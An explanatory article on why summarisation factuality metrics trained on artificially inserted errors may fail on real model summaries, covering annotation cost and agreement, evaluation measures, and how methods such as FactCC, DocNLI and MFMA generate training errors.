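# Why factuality metrics trained on artificial errors may fail on real model summaries

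## Checking a summary against its source, and training a checker without human labels

Automatic summarisation turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. The neural networks that became the main method in the late 2010s write fluently, but some of their sentences state things the document does not support. A factuality metric is a program that looks for such sentences. It takes the document (the source) and a summary, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict.

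Many factuality metrics are trained models, and training them takes thousands of summaries labelled as supported or unsupported. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so from 2019 on, developers began to make their own examples by deliberately introducing errors into correct sentences and labelling the altered versions as wrong. A metric trained on such examples may be excellent at detecting these artificial errors and still miss the mistakes that summarisation models make.

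### Factual consistency and truth

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, call a summary factually consistent when its source entails every statement in it. They distinguish checking consistency from fact checking, which may draw on everything known. A consistency checker uses only the source document, which may be wrong, so a summary that repeats an error in its source is still consistent.

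The opposite case, a summary that is true but not supported by its source, causes more trouble. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article about distributing asylum seekers among EU countries. The article mentions "Mr Juncker" without his first name or office, but a summary by BART, a leading summarisation model of the time, has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Both additions are true and most readers would welcome them, but the source supports neither, so the summary is inconsistent. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls such a summary "accurate but inconsistent".

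Researchers disagree about whether the rule should be this strict. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that unsupported content is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary, and Cao and colleagues tended toward the same view. Honovich and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, a comparison of metrics on eleven datasets, chose the strict rule on the practical ground that judgements of truth depend on what the judge knows and believes. Under the strict rule, every annotator at least works from the same text. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) still uses the strict rule, telling a language model to reject any sentence with information absent from the source, and to reject when in doubt.

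The choice between the two rules matters more when more of the additions are true. In the models that Maynez and colleagues examined in 2020, over 90% of the additions were wrong, so the two rules gave nearly the same results. In 2021, Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries. They found that 15.5% were true but unsupported, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The first study counted whole summaries and the second counted single items, so the figures do not measure a trend, but by 2021 true additions were clearly too common to ignore.

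*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a separate label for summary sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. In one example, the article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles. The inference is sound, but it requires knowing that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. This label applied to about 9% of sentences, averaged over the models tested. About 6% of the sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5 were plainly unfaithful.

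### Copied and reworded summaries, and their errors

Most of the early experiments used two collections of news articles. CNN/DM pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with the bullet-point highlights that the outlets published with them. *Get To The Point* (See et al., 2017) reports that the articles average 781 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and the summaries average 56 tokens, in just under four sentences. XSum, introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), contains 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's summary is its introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. A summary that comes with a dataset and that researchers treat as the right answer is called a reference summary.

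The collections differ most in how far the summaries depart from the source's wording. An extractive summary copies that wording, while an abstractive one restates the content in new words. Narayan and colleagues found that 83% of the pairs of adjacent words in XSum's reference summaries never occur side by side in the article, compared with about 54% in the CNN and Daily Mail collections. In *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, Liu and Lapata (2019) describe CNN/DM as "somewhat extractive" and XSum as "highly abstractive". Kryściński and colleagues observed in 2019 that model-written summaries mostly paraphrased single sentences or short stretches of the source, so altering a source sentence was then a fairly natural way to imitate a faulty summary.

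Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the faulty material comes from. Their example is an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article but the model combined them wrongly. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel isn't in the article. Adding "2016" to the election is also an extrinsic error because the article doesn't give the year, even though the year is correct.

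In their survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) instead define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. This usually gives the same result as classifying errors by origin, but not always. The Goldsmith article doesn't rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so the phrase about him is intrinsic by origin but arguably extrinsic by the survey's definition. Origin is the more useful criterion for artificial errors, because by that criterion a rule that shuffles names already in the source can produce only intrinsic errors.

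The survey's definition borrows from entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models. These models estimate the probability that one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. With the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, an entailment model can serve as a factuality metric, but long texts are a problem because developers train these models mostly on pairs of single sentences. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. Given both full texts, an entailment model put the probability that the summary follows at 0.91. The researchers then used the model to compare every summary sentence with every document sentence, and kept the highest probability for each summary sentence. The first two sentences scored 0.98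 and 0.99, and the unsupported one scored 0.04.

### From a score to a verdict

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) represents a metric as a function f(d, s) that assigns a number to a document d and a summary s. The user picks a threshold t and accepts the summary as consistent if f(d, s) is greater than t. In the example from *SummaC*, the three sentence scores average 0.67, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

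Developers normally choose t on a separate set of labelled summaries, and the best value depends on the kind of summary. For every metric whose thresholds Tang and colleagues analysed, the average threshold was higher on CNN/DM than on XSum. Heavy rewording lowers an XSum summary's score even when the summary is consistent with its source. A near-copy, which is more typical of CNN/DM, scores high almost regardless of consistency, so even a slightly lower score may indicate an error. A single threshold for both datasets is therefore likely to work badly on at least one of them.

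The share of verdicts that are right misleads when one class is rare. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of consistent summaries ranged from 6% to 91%. They therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries judged correctly and the share of inconsistent summaries judged correctly. On a hypothetical test set of 900 consistent and 100 inconsistent summaries, a checker that labeled every summary consistent would have a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

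| Metric | Correct on 900 consistent | Correct on 100 inconsistent | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% | 50% |
| Looks for errors | 720 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 79% | 75% |

Plain accuracy favours the useless metric. Balanced accuracy gives it 50%, the same as guessing.

ROC-AUC, the other common measure, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a metric scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one, and guessing again gives 50%. Suppose three consistent summaries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Only one of the six possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 83%. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold.

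A good ROC-AUC does not guarantee good verdicts, because anyone who deploys the metric must still pick a threshold. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested eleven metrics on nine of the datasets in *TRUE*, each time fitting the threshold on the other datasets. Ranking the metrics by the accuracy of their verdicts instead of by ROC-AUC changed their order, including which came first. On a set of CNN/DM summaries, BLEURT, a general-purpose metric for generated text, reached a ROC-AUC of 66.7% but an accuracy of only 18.4%. Since 81.6% of those summaries are consistent, rejecting every one would give the same accuracy. BLEURT ranked the summaries better than chance, but the threshold fitted on other datasets did not turn that ranking into useful verdicts. The same can happen when a developer tunes a metric on artificial errors and then applies it to real summaries.

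### Training labels without annotators

Kryściński and colleagues judged a large human-labelled training set too expensive. The usual alternative is weak supervision, which means training on labels produced by rules or other models. The term covers two practices that are easy to confuse.

One way to train a checker without human labels is to put an error into a correct text. The developer then knows that the altered text is inconsistent and can label it accordingly. The best-known example is FactCC, the metric of Kryściński and colleagues, which was trained on source sentences altered in several ways, including by swapping names and numbers. An error inserted this way is an artificial error, as opposed to a real error, which a summarisation model makes while summarising.

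The other practice is to train on real summaries. The developer runs summarisation models, labels their output with existing metrics or entailment models, and trains a new metric on those labels, as in *WeCheck* (2022). The training text is the kind the metric will be used on, but the labels are guesses and inherit the weaknesses of whatever produced them. Artificial errors usually come with correct labels, but the text may not resemble what summarisation models write. Although both methods count as weak supervision, the failure of a metric trained on swapped names is therefore not evidence against the approach in *WeCheck*.

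*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) says that recent detectors train on synthetic errors because human annotation is scarce. It adds that a fixed generator's errors gradually become too easy for the detector to learn anything more from them. In *FaithLens*, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a checker without human labels. They used large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Think to synthesise the training data, then filtered it.

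### Three parts of the distribution gap

The distribution gap is the difference between the examples a metric trains on and those people use it on. A 2021 survey by Huang and colleagues pointed out that developers built training examples from source sentences or reference summaries, neither of which resembles what summarisation models write. It concluded that the resulting metrics had very limited effect in real use. This conclusion covers the methods as a group and does not explain exactly what goes wrong. The gap has at least three parts, each of which harms the metrics in a different way.

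The most visible difference is in wording. An altered source sentence matches the source word for word except where it was altered, so a metric can learn to look for the one word that doesn't match. In an abstractive summary, most words don't match the source in this way, even when the summary is consistent with it.

The developer's rules also determine how many of the training errors are swapped names, wrong numbers or added negations. Summarisation models make errors in different proportions, and some of their errors may not match any of the rules.

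Finally, some training labels are wrong. A rule may swap "the UK" for "Britain" and mark the result as an error, though the meaning is unchanged. The opposite mistake, labeling an unsupported summary as consistent, is a larger risk when developers use unaltered reference summaries as consistent examples. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 XSum references and found that 76.9% contained something the article does not support. A metric trained on such examples learns to accept unsupported additions.

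The mix can lower accuracy all by itself, as a little arithmetic shows. Recall on inconsistent summaries is the share of them that the metric catches. It equals the sum, over all error types, of each type's share times the recall on that type:

recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

As an invented example, suppose a metric catches 95% of swapped names and 40% of wrongly merged statements, which combine parts of two facts into a false one. If the test errors are 90% swapped names and 10% merged statements, recall is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895. If the proportions are 30% and 70%, recall is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565, even though the metric is as good at each type of error as before. If it also judges 90% of consistent summaries correctly in both cases, balanced accuracy falls from about 90% to about 73%.

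A change in wording can alter the recall for each type of error. If the metric caught only 80% of swapped names and 30% of merged statements in reworded sentences, the 30/70 mix would give an overall recall of 0.45. Of the total drop from 0.895 to 0.45, 33 points would come from the mix and 11.5 from the wording. A developer who sees only the total cannot separate the two effects, which need different remedies. Adding more merged statements to the training data would address the first, and using more natural sentences would address the second. A change in the mix can also raise overall recall if real errors are mostly the easy ones.

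Published studies support the premise that recall differs by error type. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark of summary pairs that differ only by an error, found that nearly every metric had more trouble detecting intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones. Tang and colleagues also found that metrics' performance varied with the type of error, and that the mix of error types had shifted over time as summarisation models changed.

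### A bound on the error, and its limits

Learning theory has a general result about training on one kind of data and predicting on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a given class

error on new data ≤ error on training data + ½d + λ

plus a term for sampling error when one estimates d from a finite number of examples. Both errors are those of h. The divergence d compares the two kinds of data. For any two classifiers in the class, take the rate at which they disagree with each other on the training data and the rate at which they disagree on the new data; d is twice the largest difference between these rates that any pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both kinds of data that any single classifier in the class can reach.

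Differences in wording and error mix contribute to d, while wrong labels contribute to λ. If the training labels count references with added facts as consistent, but the people who judge real summaries count such text as inconsistent, no classifier can match both sets of labels, and λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues note that there is then no hope of finding a good classifier for the new data by training on the old data alone.

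The bound gives only the maximum error on real summaries, so even a high bound cannot show that a given metric fails. A larger gap between artificial and real examples raises this maximum but does not necessarily raise the error itself. With a training error of 0.05, a ½d of 0.60 and a λ of 0.10, the error on real summaries is at most 0.75, but it could also be 0.06. When artificial and real examples are very easy to tell apart, ½d can approach 1, and the bound then allows any error up to 100%.

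Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied the worst case in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* They assumed that all labels were correct, which removes one part of the gap. They still proved that where synthetic data leave part of the real data uncovered, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on the synthetic data and almost always wrong on the uncovered part. In an example using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, they showed a classifier with an error of 99.25% on the real images but at most 0.5% on the generated ones.

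But they had to construct that classifier deliberately. Among models they trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real images too. This result may not carry over from images to summaries. The theory allows both outcomes for a factuality metric, and only a test on real summaries with trustworthy labels can show which one occurred.

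## What human labels cost and how far annotators agree

Developers turned to artificial errors because human labels are expensive, and disagreement among annotators adds to the expense. A developer who can't rely on one person's label must pay several people to label the same item. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues tried to enlarge their test data through crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks. The workers agreed too rarely, so the researchers gave up on crowdsourcing and labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves.

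### The annotator's task

An annotator reads the source and checks the summary against it, usually one sentence at a time. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers each summary beside its article. Workers marked each summary sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear, based only on the article. To reduce searching, the interface highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. A summary counted as incorrect if it had at least one incorrect sentence.

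Some projects collect more detailed labels. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had workers decide whether a sentence was factual and, if it wasn't, choose from a list of error types, such as a wrong name or a claim that isn't in the article.

Many cases are borderline, so the instructions need rules for them. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), which deals with meeting minutes, treats "exactly 25 euros" as unsupported if the speaker said "around 25 euros". It also treats a decision as unsupported if the participants only proposed it. Annotators write a one-line reason for each label, which helps the researchers understand disagreements.

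### Measuring agreement with kappa

The plain percentage of matching labels has the same weakness as plain accuracy: two people who almost always answer "consistent" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the source. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of summaries consistent and agree on 85%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

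Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles ratings on a scale. In FRANK, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.58.

### How many workers are enough

To test this, Falke and colleagues had two annotators from their lab label 140 sentences from 50 summaries, then merged the labels into a reference standard. They also collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence and combined them using a statistical model that accounts for each worker's reliability. Agreement between the combined crowd labels and the standard was substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a kappa of 0.74.

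This result measures how well a crowd's pooled labels match those of two experts, but Kryściński and colleagues cited it as agreement between annotators, with a kappa of 0.75. They said this took 12 annotations per item, though in the original study nine workers did about as well as 12.

In the FactCC team's own trial, three workers judged each of 100 summary sentences, half of them consistent with their source. Pay was set at about $10 an hour, and workers took 225 seconds per sentence on average. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.16. In a parallel task, workers also saw highlights from a version of FactCC that marks the relevant source passage and the suspected error. The average time fell to 178 seconds and kappa rose to 0.25. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean the labels were more accurate, since workers who see the same highlights may make the same mistakes.

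Pooled labels can be good even when individual workers often disagree. If each worker is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 95% of the time. The levelling-off that Falke and colleagues saw suggests that the mistakes are not fully independent. Some errors are subtle enough to fool most workers, and adding more workers doesn't help with those.

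Pooling also explains why crowd labels can be adequate for ranking models, which only requires good averages, but poor for training or testing a metric, which requires a correct label for each summary. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) found an alpha of only 0.04 for five-point ratings of CNN/DM summaries and 0.22 for XSum. When 43 workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores changed by 0.92 points on average. Yet on XSum, the average scores for the four summarisation models were very similar across two separate halves of the annotations.

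### A rough price

Twelve judgements of 225 seconds take 45 minutes, which costs $7.50 at $10 an hour. At that rate, 2,000 items cost $15,000. FactCC's artificial training set had about a million examples, and human labels for that many would cost $7.5 million. The estimate combines figures from two studies and counts wages only, leaving out platform fees, pilot studies and rejected work. It also depends heavily on the number of workers and the time per item:

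| Assumption | Per item | 2,000 items | 1 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 judgements of 225 seconds | $7.50 | $15,000 | $7.5 million |
| 9 judgements of 225 seconds | $5.63 | $11,250 | $5.6 million |
| 3 judgements of 225 seconds | $1.88 | $3,750 | $1.9 million |
| 9 judgements at the $0.20 that Falke and colleagues paid per summary | $1.80 | $3,600 | $1.8 million |

A million labels are expensive under any of these assumptions, but a few thousand are affordable, and later experiments trained useful metrics on about that many.

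Errors are also rare in good summaries, so most of the money goes on labelling correct text. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful, as Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5, a developer has to label nearly 17,000 sentences to find 1,000 errors. At $7.50 per sentence, that costs about $125,000. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still gave the rarity of errors and the cost of annotation as reasons for building a benchmark of more than 42,000 examples from artificial errors.

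### Training annotators, or hiring experts

Training and screening workers can reduce the number needed to label each sentence. Pagnoni and colleagues gave their crowd workers a tutorial, required more than 85% on a qualification test, and used artificial errors to keep checking them during the work. The majority verdict of three such workers matched an expert's with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences, while Falke and colleagues reached 0.74 with nine workers. The difference may be partly due to the summaries used, because kappa tends to be higher when neither label is rare. Falke and colleagues used only CNN/DM, where most sentences are correct, while Pagnoni and colleagues' sample included XSum, where errors are common.

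Experts cost more per hour than crowd workers. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports paying postgraduate specialists $30 an hour, and *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports a slightly higher rate. Thirty dollars is three times the wage in the FactCC trial, so one expert judgement costs about as much as three crowd judgements that each take the same time. Experts may still be worth the extra money, because they can agree closely with each other. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, two language-technology researchers agreed with a kappa between 0.82 and 1.00, depending on the type of error.

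Untrained crowd workers have remained unreliable. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, spent almost £800 on labels for 496 short hotel descriptions written by language models. Only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. When in-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors, slightly over half were not errors. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong.

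### Agreement in the standard test sets

Tang and colleagues combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact, which covers summaries of CNN/DM and XSum articles. Six of the nine have published agreement figures, ranging from 0.34 to 0.81:

| Dataset | Annotators | Unit labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.34 (XSum), 0.51 (CNN/DM) |
| CLIFF | 2 experts | Word | 0.35 (XSum), 0.45 (CNN/DM) |
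| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.53 |
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers, 3 authors | Whole summary | 0.70 |
| XSumFaith (Maynez and colleagues) | 3 trained annotators | Span of words | 0.80 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Name, number or similar item | 0.81 |

The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, because the datasets differ in what annotators labelled and on what scale. (FRANK's own paper gives 0.58, not 0.53.) Trained annotators mostly agreed more than crowd workers did, but CLIFF's two experts, who labelled individual words, agreed no more than QAGS's crowd workers.

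A single agreement figure can also hide differences between groups of annotators. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that SummEval's experts agreed well with each other on consistency, with an alpha of 0.798, but that their agreement with the crowd workers was no higher than 0.247 on any quality they rated.

Some summaries appear in more than one of the nine datasets. When Tang and colleagues removed the duplicates, they found 100 summaries that were labelled consistent in one dataset and inconsistent in another. Of these, 98 were conflicts between FRANK and XSumFaith and two were between FRANK and SummEval. They settled all 100 by their own judgement. Before that, no metric could have matched both labels for any of these summaries.

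### How wrong labels limit a metric's score

Even a perfect metric loses points when the human label is wrong, and balanced accuracy can magnify the loss. Suppose annotators label 900 consistent and 100 inconsistent summaries, and mislabel 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. They then label 135 summaries inconsistent, of which 45 are actually consistent, and 865 consistent, of which 10 are actually inconsistent. A perfect metric matches 67% of the inconsistent labels and 99% of the consistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is 83%, although only 5.5% of all labels are wrong. The drop is large because mislabelled consistent summaries make up a third of the smaller set, and balanced accuracy weights both sets equally.

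Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such mistakes in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including AggreFact. Four language models judged every item, and automatic checks then picked out 344 for which a model had given a convincing argument against the human label. The researchers examined these by hand, at about four minutes each, and found that 117 items (6.7% of the total) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the CNN/DM part, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, which fits the arithmetic above.

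Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items raised nine checkers' macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, dropped from second place to fifth. Some of the improvement comes from using language models to choose which labels to re-examine, which tended to make the corrections favour those models' verdicts. The researchers left the four screening models out of the ranking but included closely related models.

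Human labels can also be too lenient. *Averaging Bias* tested whether annotators who give one verdict on a whole summary reject it for a single bad sentence. Five language models judged every sentence in four benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average sentence judgement more closely than the lowest one for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. Annotators therefore seem to accept some summaries that are only mostly right.

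All five models found a bad sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A human reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed 61 as errors. A metric that averages over sentences can therefore rank above a stricter one, because its lenient scores match the annotators' lenient labels.

### Language models as annotators

Labeling with a language model is much cheaper than paying people if the developer runs a small model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns opinions in short texts, reports that a self-hosted model costs at most about $0.0025 per example. Three crowd labels cost £0.41, and a single label from GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model, costs about $0.36. Checking summaries would cost more when the source documents are long.

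The evidence on quality is mixed, and most of it comes from models that have since been replaced. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the majority label from three human passes on 522 customer-support cases at Airbnb, using an expert's labels as the standard. GPT-4o was about 15 times faster and scored higher on truthfulness, with an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.525 against 0.385. Neither score is high, and GPT-4o's precision was only 0.41, so most of its flags were false alarms.

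Schmidtová and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked far too many errors in the hotel texts, while o3-mini, another OpenAI model, marked far too few. In *Rating Roulette*, the best agreement between a language model and the SummEval experts on consistency was 0.726. This was somewhat below the experts' agreement with each other but far above that of the crowd workers.

Some developers have let language models label whole training sets, as Google did for TrueTeacher in 2023. Others divide the work between models and people. After the screening by Seo and colleagues, people had to check only 19.7% of the items, but the screening could not catch a wrong label that all four models agreed with. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators saw the most relevant quarter of the source highlighted and could consult language models on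 hard cases if they asked at least three. Labels made this way are not fully independent of the models. If a metric built on one of those models is tested against these labels, it may get credit for mistakes that it shares with them.

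## How artificial errors are made from source sentences and reference summaries

To make an artificial error, a developer first needs a text that is consistent with its source. FactCC starts from a sentence in the source, which the source supports by definition. Most later methods start from the reference summary, which reads like a real summary but may contain claims that the source doesn't support.

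An invented news story allows a comparison of the methods on the same text:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in March, after engineers found cracks in the roof. Councillor Maria Dent said she had backed the closure because repairs would cost £2.4 million. The council has set aside £900,000 this year for all its buildings. Owen Pike, who chairs the swimming club, said its 310 members may move to the pool in Norbridge, which reopened in June.

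Its reference summary has two sentences, in the style of CNN/DM:

> Harwick council will close its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof. The swimming club's 310 members may move to Norbridge.

Several methods use a neural network to choose the new words. The example outputs for these methods are also invented, and they show the kind of text each method tends to produce.

### FactCC's altered source sentences

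FactCC's training data requires source documents but no summaries. Kryściński and colleagues used the articles in CNN/DM and processed each one as follows:

1. Split the article into sentences and pick one at random. Store it as a consistent example.
2. Translate the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. Store the result as another consistent example.
3. Take every sentence stored so far, including the back-translations, and apply each of the error-making changes to it: swap a name, swap a number, swap a pronoun, or add or remove a "not". Store each result as an inconsistent example.
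4. Add noise to all the examples, whatever their label, by duplicating or deleting words at random.

If the procedure picks the second sentence of the Harwick story, it could produce these examples:

| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Councillor Maria Dent said she had backed the closure because repairs would cost £2.4 million. | Consistent |
| Back-translation | Councillor Maria Dent said she supported the closure because the repairs would cost £2.4 million. | Consistent |
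| Name swap | Councillor Owen Pike said she had backed the closure because repairs would cost £2.4 million. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Councillor Maria Dent said she had backed the closure because repairs would cost £900,000. | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | Councillor Maria Dent said he had backed the closure because repairs would cost £2.4 million. | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Councillor Maria Dent said she hadn't backed the closure because repairs would cost £2.4 million. | Inconsistent |
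| Noise | Councillor Maria Dent said said she had backed the closure because repairs would cost £2.4 million. | Unchanged |

The replacement names and numbers always come from the same article. Names of people, places and organisations form one group, and dates and all other numbers form another. A place can therefore replace a person, and one of the paper's examples turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The noise imitates the repeated and missing words in the output of neural summarisers, to make the metric robust to them.

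One back-translation and four changes that introduce errors turn a sentence into two consistent examples and up to eight inconsistent ones. But many sentences have no number or no pronoun to swap, and the finished set of 1,003,355 examples was almost evenly balanced, with 50.2% inconsistent. The program also recorded where each sentence came from and which words it had changed. This took no extra work, and the researchers used the records to train the version of FactCC that highlights evidence and suspected errors.

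Kryściński and colleagues chose which changes to make by studying real summaries, in which wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors. They also saw common-sense mistakes, but found these hard to express as rules, so the training data has none.

The design relies on the researchers' stated assumption that summarisers mostly paraphrase single sentences or short spans. The training data therefore lack the errors that arise when summarisers combine sentences. For example, a summariser might write "Harwick council will close its pool in March after setting aside £900,000 for its buildings", which joins two true statements with a link that the article doesn't make. None of FactCC's rules can produce that sentence. Luo, Fan and colleagues raise the same objection in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, and add that single-word changes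 may be too limited to cover the variety of real errors.

### Swapping words in reference summaries

The simplest way to use reference summaries is to apply FactCC's rules to them. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) did this with CNN/DM in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*. They replaced a name, number, date or pronoun with another of the same type from the article, which rules out swaps like "coach Bordeaux". In the Harwick summary, "March" could become "June".

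In one example, an article about illness on a cruise ship mentions 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers. The altered version changes "100 passengers and crew members" in the reference summary to "95 passengers and crew members". A metric can't catch this error by checking for numbers that are missing from the article, because 95 appears there.

The researchers altered 30% of the references, a share they took from a 2018 estimate of how often real summaries contain errors. This gave 85,583 altered summaries out of 287,227: 35,113 with a wrong name, 20,204 with a wrong pronoun, 16,858 with a wrong date and 13,408 with a wrong number. They used the data to train a model to restore the original summaries. The model also served as a factuality metric, since they counted any summary it changed as "inconsistent".

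DocNLI lets language models choose the new words. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, used references from CNN/DM and two other news collections, DUC2001 and Curation, and altered them in three ways:

- **Word replacement.** The program hides eight verbs, nouns, names or numbers, and the language model BERT fills each gap with the word it finds most likely. BERT doesn't receive the article. The Harwick summary might become "Harwick council will close its doors in 2019 after police found cracks in the walls. The football club's 100 players may move to London."
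- **Entity replacement.** The program replaces five names, dates or numbers with others of the same type, from the article or from elsewhere in the summary. It skips summaries with fewer than five, which would exclude the Harwick summary.
- **Sentence replacement.** A text generator called CTRL receives the part of the summary before a randomly chosen sentence and writes a new sentence in its place. The second Harwick sentence might become "A council spokesman said the work would take two years."

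Eight replacements in a 24-word summary make it almost certainly inconsistent, but also less like an ordinary summary. Yin and colleagues found that a classifier could partly tell altered summaries from real ones without the article, so they added pairs in which an altered summary serves as the source. If the source is the altered Harwick summary with one more sentence inserted, the altered summary is labelled "consistent". If the source is the altered summary, the original reference is labelled "inconsistent". A metric therefore can't label these pairs correctly just by recognising altered text.

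DocNLI's full training set has 942,314 pairs. Some of them come from existing entailment and question-answering data, so a metric trained on this set learns from more than altered summaries.

### Hiding phrases and letting a model refill them

BERT's guesses in DocNLI can stray far from the story because it fills the gaps without the article. But a model that receives the whole article may fill them correctly, and then there is no error. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, looked for a middle course. Their method, MFMA, hides noun phrases and names in both the article and the reference summary. It then trains BART to reconstruct the original reference by minimising

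loss = −Σₜ log P(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, masked summary, masked article)

where Sₜ is the t-th token of the original reference. The loss is small when BART gives each correct token a high probability. In effect, BART learns to make good guesses from incomplete information. The researchers trained it on half of the CNN/DM training set and ran it on the other half, so it had to guess about stories it had never processed.

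In the Harwick summary, the program might hide six of the eight noun phrases, leaving only "March" and "the roof". With much of the article also hidden, BART could write: "Harwick council will close its library in March after inspectors found damp in the roof. The swimming club's 310 members may move to the university." BART has recovered two of the hidden phrases and got four wrong, but the result still reads like a summary of a local news story.

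The share of hidden text controls how wrong the output is. In one example, Lee and colleagues hid 60% of the phrases in the summary of an article on Tropical Storm Andrea and varied the share hidden in the article. With 40% of the article's phrases hidden, the output was almost identical to the reference. At 80%, "little change in strength" became "a significant increase in strength". With every phrase hidden, BART added a hurricane watch for the East Coast. The best setting hid 60% of the phrases in the article and 80% of those in the summary. Lee and colleagues chose it by testing the resulting metrics on FactCC's human-labelled development set, so human labels influenced the method, though not as training examples.

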